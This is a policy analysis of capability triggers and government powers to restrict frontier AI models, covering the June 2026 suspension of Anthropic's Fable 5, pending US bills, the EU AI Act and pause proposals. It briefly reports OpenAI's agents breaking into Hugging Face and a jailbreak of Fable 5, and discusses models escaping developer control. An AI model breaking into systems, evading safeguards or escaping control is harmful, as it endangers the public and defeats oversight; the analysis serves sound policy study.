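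GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, found that the department had still not formally rescinded the rule. A threshold for model weights therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but nobody applied it after the department's press release. GAO also concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

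### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations, for securing their software. The Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts that by then Anthropic's dispute with the military over unrestricted use of its models had reached two federal courts, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk.

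On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, which Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of a newer model, Mythos 5. The presidential order that set up the voluntary tests, issued a week earlier, stated that it did not create a licensing scheme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the Diffusion Rule would have exempted. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned the models off for everyone.

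A restriction on foreigners thus became a complete shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to the law firm's clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need controls to check their users' nationality. The Diffusion Rule could not have had this effect even if the government had enforced it, because foreign customers could have kept using the models remotely.

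On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

The government never published its evidence. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

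Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence look weak, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But the reason officials gave for lifting the order was no more specific. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who are not authorized to have them. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Another developer could not tell from either explanation which safeguards would be enough.

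Critics objected mainly to this lack of rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. It suspected that no company could yet prevent all jailbreaks, and warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would therefore stop almost all releases.

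Others thought the order exposed a licensing system that the government denied having. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme was in practice compulsory preapproval. The Center for American Progress made much the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, had pointed out that the government needed a statute, existing or new, to lawfully require preclearance. The order of 12 June relied on an existing one, export-control law. Congress wrote that law for goods and technology going abroad, so the government can use it to keep a model from foreigners, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether the model is safe to sell at home.

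The order also affected other companies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 15 June that the order threatened to set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Eleven days later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organizations that the government had vetted. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) warned that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. If the best open models are only about four months behind, foreign customers who lose access to an American model may soon find a substitute.

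The episode is good evidence that the American government can use its existing powers to take a model off the market within days, since it acted three days after the launch of Fable 5. It is much weaker evidence about anything else. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the order prevented an attack, and the dispute with the Pentagon makes it hard to know whether another developer would have received the same letter. The government sent OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute, a request before its launch instead of an order afterward.

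### What a published trigger would have changed

If the cyber trigger had been law in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview would probably have crossed the threshold in April, because the trigger's condition resembles the ability for which Anthropic held the model back. Nobody has run the hypothetical ten-system test on it, however. An order then would have changed little, since Anthropic was already limiting the model to vetted defenders. But it would have given other developers and Anthropic's future customers at least about six weeks' warning that a model of this class could not go on general sale until the order ended.

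Fable 5 would have needed its own test. Because the testing institute runs the test with safeguards off, the model would presumably have scored about as well as Mythos 5. The director and the minister have up to 21 days in total to act, so testers would have had to finish by 19 May to guarantee an order by 9 June. That seems feasible, since Anthropic says the American government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Break-ins into sealed copies of real systems during the test would then have triggered the order before any customer had the model.

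The jailbreak Anthropic described would not have met the condition on 12 June. The cyber trigger requires a model to find unknown flaws and turn them into working break-ins, but Fable 5 reportedly found known flaws and did not break into any system. If officials had stronger evidence, they would have had to show it to the institute's director, who could have checked it.

A published trigger might not have been better for Anthropic. An order signed on 9 June would have run for 90 days, until 7 September, five times as long as the real one. The director may also renew the order if users can still get past the safeguards. If no developer can prevent every jailbreak, that clause could keep a model off the market indefinitely over a harmless bypass.

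The exit rule in the example therefore needs redrafting. One remedy is to use the same test to end the order as to start it. Testers would run Fable 5 against the ten systems again, this time with its safeguards on and using every jailbreak they know, and the order would end as soon as the model broke into fewer than three. The director could renew it only if the model still broke into at least three, or if the weights were easy to steal.

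Under this version, the testers' work before the launch would have counted. They had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, so Fable 5 might have passed and gone on sale on 9 June as planned. When officials learned of the new jailbreak, the institute could have added it to the test and had a score in about a week. The model would have come off the market again if the score was high, and otherwise Anthropic's customers could have seen from the score why it was still on sale.

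Even then, the Commerce Department could have sent its letter of 12 June, because a trigger doesn't stop officials from using other powers when no model meets its condition. To give developers the predictability that Anthropic asked for, a legislature would also have to make the trigger the only legal basis for such an order. That would have ruled out the June letter, along with any quick response to a danger the drafters had not foreseen.

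## Emergency reviews and powers to hold back a model

The Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026 under a law that Congress had written for exported goods. Other instruments are meant specifically for AI models. Some start a government review before a model's release, and others let officials hold the model back. By December 2026, the United States had a presidential order and several competing bills, the European Union had a statute in force, and California legislators had just introduced bills. None of these instruments contains a complete capability trigger. Most depend on a condition other than a demonstrated ability, and most let officials do nothing once the condition is met.

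### The order of 2 June

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 singles out models by their demonstrated hacking ability. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of that ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, adds that the NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting White House and other security officials.

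The order requires very little after that. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before a wider release. The developer is then supposed to make a limited release to "trusted partners" that it chooses together with the government. A developer that declines breaks no law, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. Levi and colleagues expect such a developer to face only indirect consequences, such as a weaker position when it bids for government contracts.

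The agencies also had to work out how developers would take part. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at another firm, give the deadline as 1 August. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished this framework in early August and declined to publish it. The think tank describes covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, but that can't be the whole definition, because the classified test concerns only hacking. A model that led the world in designing biological viruses but was poor at breaking into computers would presumably not be covered.

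OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early version of the process. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The hold lasted 12 days and ended more than three weeks before the agencies' deadline, so officials may well have decided without a finished test.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it objects to secret criteria. It imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee access as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other party's. A published threshold would let outsiders see whether a model should have been on restricted release at all, but it would not stop this kind of favouritism, since officials would still choose the partners.

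*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers, and Levi and colleagues call the American order light-touch by comparison. The Act's main condition is that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply without any official's decision, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

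The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. It may consider the model's results on capability tests, its autonomy and its number of users, among other things. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. These provisions are the closest the Act comes to a capability condition, and they could cover an unusually dangerous model trained with little compute.

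The stronger measures all depend on the Commission's judgement. It may demand documents and run its own tests on the model. If those tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it may ask the developer to add safeguards. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not set a test score at which the Commission must demand a withdrawal, or a date on which a withdrawal would lapse.

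The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, so by late 2026 developers who refused its requests risked a fine. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the emergency power that comes closest to having all five parts of a trigger is in the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, describes this version as the core of an earlier, broader draft, without its provisions on subjects such as the workforce.

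The power's condition is an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a very harmful incident. The incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to happen in one of these ways:

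- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is ambiguous. A risk can be present today even if the harm is a year away. On that reading, the government could act against a model able to shut down a power grid before anyone plans to use it that way. But a judge might give "imminent" its everyday meaning and ask for signs that an attack is near, which would leave the government almost no time to act. Either way, the bill improves on SB 53, under which most reporting duties begin only after harm.

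Nobody in Congress has specified a test. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization. Each organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied to the Commerce Department for a licence. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then decide whether to act.

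The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists much more exact rules for an order. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state each order's basis and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer met them. The developer could demand a quick hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that disobeyed would risk a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

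Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would also make this section the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would provide some of the predictability Anthropic had asked for, but it might not have blocked the June order. Officials cited "diversion risks" when explaining why that order ended, and they could give the same kind of reason again.

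The July bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer that learned to build equally capable models with less computation could therefore escape the emergency power. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that include capability thresholds. Each developer would choose its own thresholds, and crossing one would not trigger any government action. Legislators could change this with a short amendment requiring the Secretary to open a review whenever a developer reported that a model had crossed a threshold.

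Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and smaller bills

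Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model goes on sale unless the Secretary intervenes, whereas MONITOR requires a licence, which keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. An indecisive or understaffed regulator would therefore let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and delay harmless ones under MONITOR. A licence removes the main weakness of discretionary powers, but it makes every advanced model wait, including those in which tests would find no dangerous abilities.

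The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also create emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

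Testing before internal use matters most for automated AI research, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it. SAFE AI would also let the American testing center make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could require a set level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It would still have to decide when to use this power.

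Hashim and colleagues see delay as the bill's biggest problem. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would grow about 70-fold in that time. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold. An evaluation programme designed for the models of 2026 could be useless by the time it starts. Until then, the Secretary could halt models but would have few evaluators to help decide which ones.

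Congress has passed none of these bills. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Two narrower proposals each contain one part of a trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described in July, mostly covers the action. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, and it would require the companies to build the technical means to obey. Having those means in place would shorten the last stage of a response under any of the other bills.

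The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the American testing center track how far AI systems can develop new models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill follows a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Even with good measurements, Congress would still have to decide how much automation should trigger a response and what that response should be.

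*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, comes closer to a government-set capability threshold. Government agencies would sort models into published hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as they already classify nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories. Each level would require its own safeguards, which would make the scheme an if-then commitment written by the state. It would set developers' obligations, but officials would still need a separate power to hold back a model.

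### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on it on 16 October 2026, and the company later confirmed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

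In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* pointed out that Commerce would in effect become the only agency able to stop such a model. By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

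Anthropic's draft uses the same harm figures as the July FRONTIER bill, 50 people and $1 billion. The bill would also make its emergency power exclusive on these grounds. The draft is weaker because its list of dangers is shorter and, as reported, leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Its evaluators would also only have to register with the Commerce Department, while the bill would require them to win a licence by demonstrating their independence from the industry. Under both proposals, the developer could pay its evaluators.

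Anthropic's draft also seems to require that the harm itself be imminent, which rules out a buffer. In the earlier inequality, this raises *p*, the share of alarms that are genuine, but lowers *B*, the harm the government avoids by acting sooner. That could be sensible for a national shutdown of AI development. But a false alarm that delays one model for 90 days does much less harm, so the case for waiting is weaker. Anthropic's own models had been taken off the market four months earlier on evidence it considered trivial, so it had good reason to want a high bar, as well as a commercial interest in one.

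### California's bills

California already regulates frontier developers through SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check the claims. The report concludes that the state will need stronger evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research.

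Legislators proposed both on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a reading of the two main bills, Mowshowitz (2026) says they carry out the recommendations of another November report, from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration, and in places go further. California's attorney general is sponsoring both bills.

The first, AB 1, would put evaluators inside AI companies and lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. It would also count recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) as a catastrophic risk, and it has a section on emergency shutdowns. Mowshowitz strongly supports it, subject to technical corrections.

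The second, SB 27, is more aggressive. It would cap the share of a company's computation used for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The government could also limit how fast capabilities advance and decide when to change those limits. Some of these rules would apply without any test result, whereas a capability trigger would impose the same restrictions only after a model had shown that it could automate research. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation. He endorses it now because he thinks self-improvement could be less than a year away. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about caps based on a share of a company's computation.

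### The instruments compared

The table compares the main federal proposals and the EU Act on the five parts of a trigger. Where no expiry date has been reported, the last column shows when the grounds for holding back the model would no longer apply.

| Instrument | Condition | Measurement | Who decides | Action | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Hacking ability above a secret level | Classified test | NSA director designates the model | Developer may give early access and limit its release | Access ends after 30 days at most; no published end to limited release |
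| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Computation, then the Commission's own tests | Commission | Commission may demand safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | No set date |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10^26 operations | Licensed outside assessors choose their methods | Commerce Secretary | Secretary may suspend or restrict the model | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding |
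| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Independent organizations | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Model stays off the market | Regulator approves the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Secretary may block release | Model meets the standards and no longer seems too dangerous |
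| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Registered outside evaluators | Commerce Department | Department may block release or use | Risk is no longer imminent |

The June order is the only one of the six whose condition is a specific tested ability, and the only one that cannot compel a developer to do anything. The sponsors of SAFE AI have left the regulator to decide whether to make it a true capability trigger. The regulator could do so by writing standards that, for instance, forbid the release of any model that breaks into three of ten sealed systems.

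### One model under seven rules

A hypothetical example makes the differences in timing clearer. A large American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days, finishes on 1 March and plans to release it worldwide on 1 May. On 20 March outside testers report that the model broke into four of the ten systems in the cyber trigger's test, one more than the threshold. The example assumes that every bill is law in the version described above, that agencies have written all the necessary rules, and that the cyber trigger is in force.

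If the developer trains at a steady rate, the model passes 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 on the thirtieth. The EU and FRONTIER rules therefore cover it long before anyone knows what it can do.

| Instrument | What happens without an official's choice | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer notifies the Commission within about two weeks of the third day of training | Commission may test the model or demand its restriction or withdrawal |
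| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model before staff use it, probably in early March | Secretary may block its release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Assessors alert the Secretary by 23 March, if they judge the risk imminent | Secretary may suspend the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators alert the Commerce Department by 23 March, if they judge the risk imminent | Department may block the model |
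| Order of 2 June | Nothing | Developer may give the government access from 1 April and limit the release |
| Cyber trigger | Director certifies the score by 3 April, and the minister bars general release by 10 April | Nothing until 9 July, when the order lapses or the director renews it |
| MONITOR Act | Model stays off the market on 1 May unless the regulator has approved it | Regulator may approve or refuse it |

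If officials do no more than the law requires, only the cyber trigger and the MONITOR Act are sure to hold the model back on 1 May. The MONITOR Act would also have held back a model that broke into no systems, until the Act's regulator had finished checking it.

The FRONTIER Act could work faster than the cyber trigger, since the Secretary could issue a provisional order on 23 March. If a final order followed when that one expired, the two could hold the model until 5 August without a renewal. But this depends on how the assessors interpret four break-ins, because they would have to decide whether a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable and whether the risk was already present. Under Anthropic's draft, they might well conclude on 20 March that no harm was imminent, because the model was still inside the company and no attacker could use it. The harm might look imminent only after the release,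 when customers were already using the model.

Now suppose the developer reaches the same hacking ability with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model falls below the thresholds in the EU and California's AB 1, and far below the one in the July FRONTIER bill. The cyber trigger would still stop it. The NSA could designate it as a covered model, but only if the developer chose to take part. The European Commission could bring it under the AI Act by a separate decision, perhaps after an alert from the scientific panel.

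## Pauses, emergency plans and mobilization

The instruments above hold back one model at a time. A trigger could also start much larger actions, such as a halt to all frontier development in a country, a shift of the industry's computers and staff to other work, or a government takeover. A false alarm would then do far more damage. With the invented numbers used earlier, an automatic national pause was worthwhile only if more than 76% of alarms were genuine. Most proposals for large actions leave more to judgement than the cyber trigger does, or commit the government only to having a plan ready.

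### A one-month pause

In a note published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that the United States commit now to pausing frontier AI development for one month when an "intelligence explosion" begins. He means a period in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, possibly within months or a few years. During the pause, the US would host an international convention to draft treaties for what comes next.

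A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun. Benchmarks would guide the panel but not bind it, and they could cover investment and the wider economy as well as AI test results. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI systems pose a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put some pressure on the leading country, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see the explosion approaching and delegates can use capable AI systems to help them deliberate.

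Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The agenda would include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The US would probably keep the final say. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the US wrote almost alone and whose membership was partly a reward for countries that had joined the Allies.

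This outline has all five parts of a trigger, but MacAskill describes it as unfinished and does not plan to pursue it. He gives no benchmark levels and does not say who would appoint the panel. The panel would keep some of the deliberation that a strict trigger removes, so it should catch some false alarms. But a president who opposed the pause could prevent it by appointing sceptics to the panel.

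MacAskill raises most of the objections himself. One is that a country in the lead has little reason to stop, because it could gain enormous power by pressing on. He replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an upheaval in which they might lose their positions, and thinks they would give up a small part of enormous gains.

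The plan works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead, which MacAskill expects but does not take for granted. If Chinese developers trail American ones by four months, about the gap between the best open and closed models, a one-month pause that China ignored would use up a quarter of the American lead. MacAskill counts it as an advantage that delegates could extend the convention, but extending it to four months would use up the whole lead.

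The convention may start some time after the panel's decision, and in a very fast takeoff (the stage when AI progress accelerates sharply) the explosion could be far advanced by then. MacAskill thinks a takeoff within days or weeks is very unlikely, but for that case he suggests agreeing on the pause beforehand, so that it starts as soon as the panel declares the threshold crossed. The table shows how much the delay matters, using the 89-day doubling time of METR's time horizon and assuming that progress speeds up by a fixed factor.

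| Speed of progress | Growth in horizon during a two-week delay | Growth in horizon during a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 89-day doubling | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Three times faster | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Ten times faster | 3.0-fold | 10-fold |
| Thirty times faster | 26-fold | 1,100-fold |

If AI time horizons doubled every 89 days, a month's pause would prevent little growth, and a two-week delay in starting it would hardly matter. At ten times that rate, the pause would hold off a tenfold increase, which supports MacAskill's view that a month is worth most at the start of the intelligence explosion. But the horizon would triple before the pause began if the government took two weeks to start it. At thirty times the 89-day rate, only an automatic pause would help much.

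MacAskill finds regulating now, without waiting for a convention, the most compelling alternative. He replies that later delegates would have better AI assistance, clearer evidence and more political support, and that scheduling a convention would prompt governments to do much of the drafting early. A reader who commented on the note worried that everyone might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes while slower dangers accumulate, and that some countries might promise large concessions only because they expect never to have to make them.

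### Pacing instead of pausing

By the summer of 2026, much of the AI industry was discussing a milder idea, "pacing". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI company employees, gave three reasons for developing the means to do it: AI companies might be close to automating AI research, progress could then exceed people's ability to understand or control the systems, and competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

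The letter called for the means to slow down but did not specify when to use them. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. In the same month, OpenAI briefly paused its own model training in response to an incident rather than a preset threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause came after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause shows that a company can stop training at short notice, but it did not bind anyone else.

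The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August 2026 and tried to define "pacing". It found good evidence that companies were moving rapidly towards automated research, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It wanted any slowdown to depend on thresholds. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set the thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research.

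Those resources would go to wider use of existing AI, such as serving customers and building new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer. The safety work could improve the models or make society more resilient, for instance with stronger defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also argues that planning now reduces the risk of a panicked response later, such as a ban on data centers.

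Under the plan, the American testing center would write guidelines containing the thresholds, if-then commitments, required levels of human oversight and instructions for moving the resources. But crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources". IFP says it is not recommending that the government and companies commit to carrying out any particular set of guidelines. It sees the main value in officials and companies planning together for the day after explosive growth begins.

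This is about as loose as a capability trigger can be, which suits the subject because testers still need months to judge how far AI has automated research, and nobody knows which level of automation is dangerous. A firm promise would therefore rest on a threshold that policymakers would probably want to change later. But officials who are only required to consider acting may still be deliberating when the growth is well under way. IFP's proposal to raise the testing center's budget from about $10 million a year to at least $84 million would help with this more than stricter wording would.

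Outsiders could at least measure a shift in resources. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A cap would then limit the share spent on making models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

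The proposed cap would start on a fixed date. Starting it when AI reaches a stated level of research ability would spare companies the burden if AI never reached that level, but it would require measuring that ability, a problem the fixed date avoids.

Several other proposals use the word "pacing" for different rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers create AI systems above a specified level of capability. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay on pacing, from November, includes a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

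Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the opposite order, with a pause in AI research as soon as possible and negotiations with China afterwards. If the negotiations failed, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. On this view, a trigger comes too late because the reasons for pausing already exist. A threshold would not resolve the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland about how hard the safety problem is.

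Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. But he expects governments to attempt it soon, after more incidents or faster progress alarm them, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has designed a better one.

### Emergency plans

A government can commit in advance to activating an emergency plan even if it will not commit to a pause. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended formal plans for particular AI emergencies, possibly with "red-lines" or "triggers" that specify when officials must activate them. A plan would contain simple flowcharts, contact details for AI companies and cloud providers, and the most important steps for each situation. Officials would rehearse it in regular drills.

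In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, a company's new AI system speeds up its research tenfold, and some employees fear the consequences but don't know whom in government to tell. Even if they reach a junior official who passes the warning up, a step the researchers call escalation, a superior may not understand why faster AI research is a national security problem and may dismiss the warning. If a plan named such a speedup as a trigger, the junior official could point to that rule instead of having to convince the superior of the danger.

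Activating an emergency plan by mistake also does little harm, since some officials lose a few days and gain some practice. The threshold for activation can therefore be low. In the cyber trigger's test, for example, one break-in out of ten could activate the plan, while blocking release would still require three.

A plan is of little use if the government cannot carry it out. A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of what governments lack. They rated 13 capabilities and found that all but one needed advance preparation. They defined a capability as something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing AI models already in use. They compared each capability with imagined crises in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose the crises for variety instead of likelihood, because a government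 that prepares only for the most likely crisis will probably face a different one. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, the raters asked whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. Existing institutions could handle part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks. Loss of control looked much harder to handle. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, and a national pause would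 need much the same powers.

With so few capabilities and raters, these results can only suggest priorities. A full exercise would need ratings for 1,820 pairings of capabilities and scenarios. The researchers also acknowledge that another team would have chosen different scenarios. They assumed a generically competent government, so the ratings can't show how ready any actual country is. Their most practical advice depends little on the scores. At little cost, governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check whether officials already have working contacts with AI companies, regulators and allies.

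### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Countries can prepare for international negotiations in the same way. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that diplomats draft before a crisis and governments adopt when one arrives. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft had existed for years, so countries could agree relatively quickly once they were politically ready.

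Such a draft has to specify its scope, main obligations and enforcement methods in advance. The rest should be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis. Existing bodies should enforce it where possible. Chatham House also suggests red lines that would trigger particular procedures, such as threat reporting when AI helps someone design a biological weapon.

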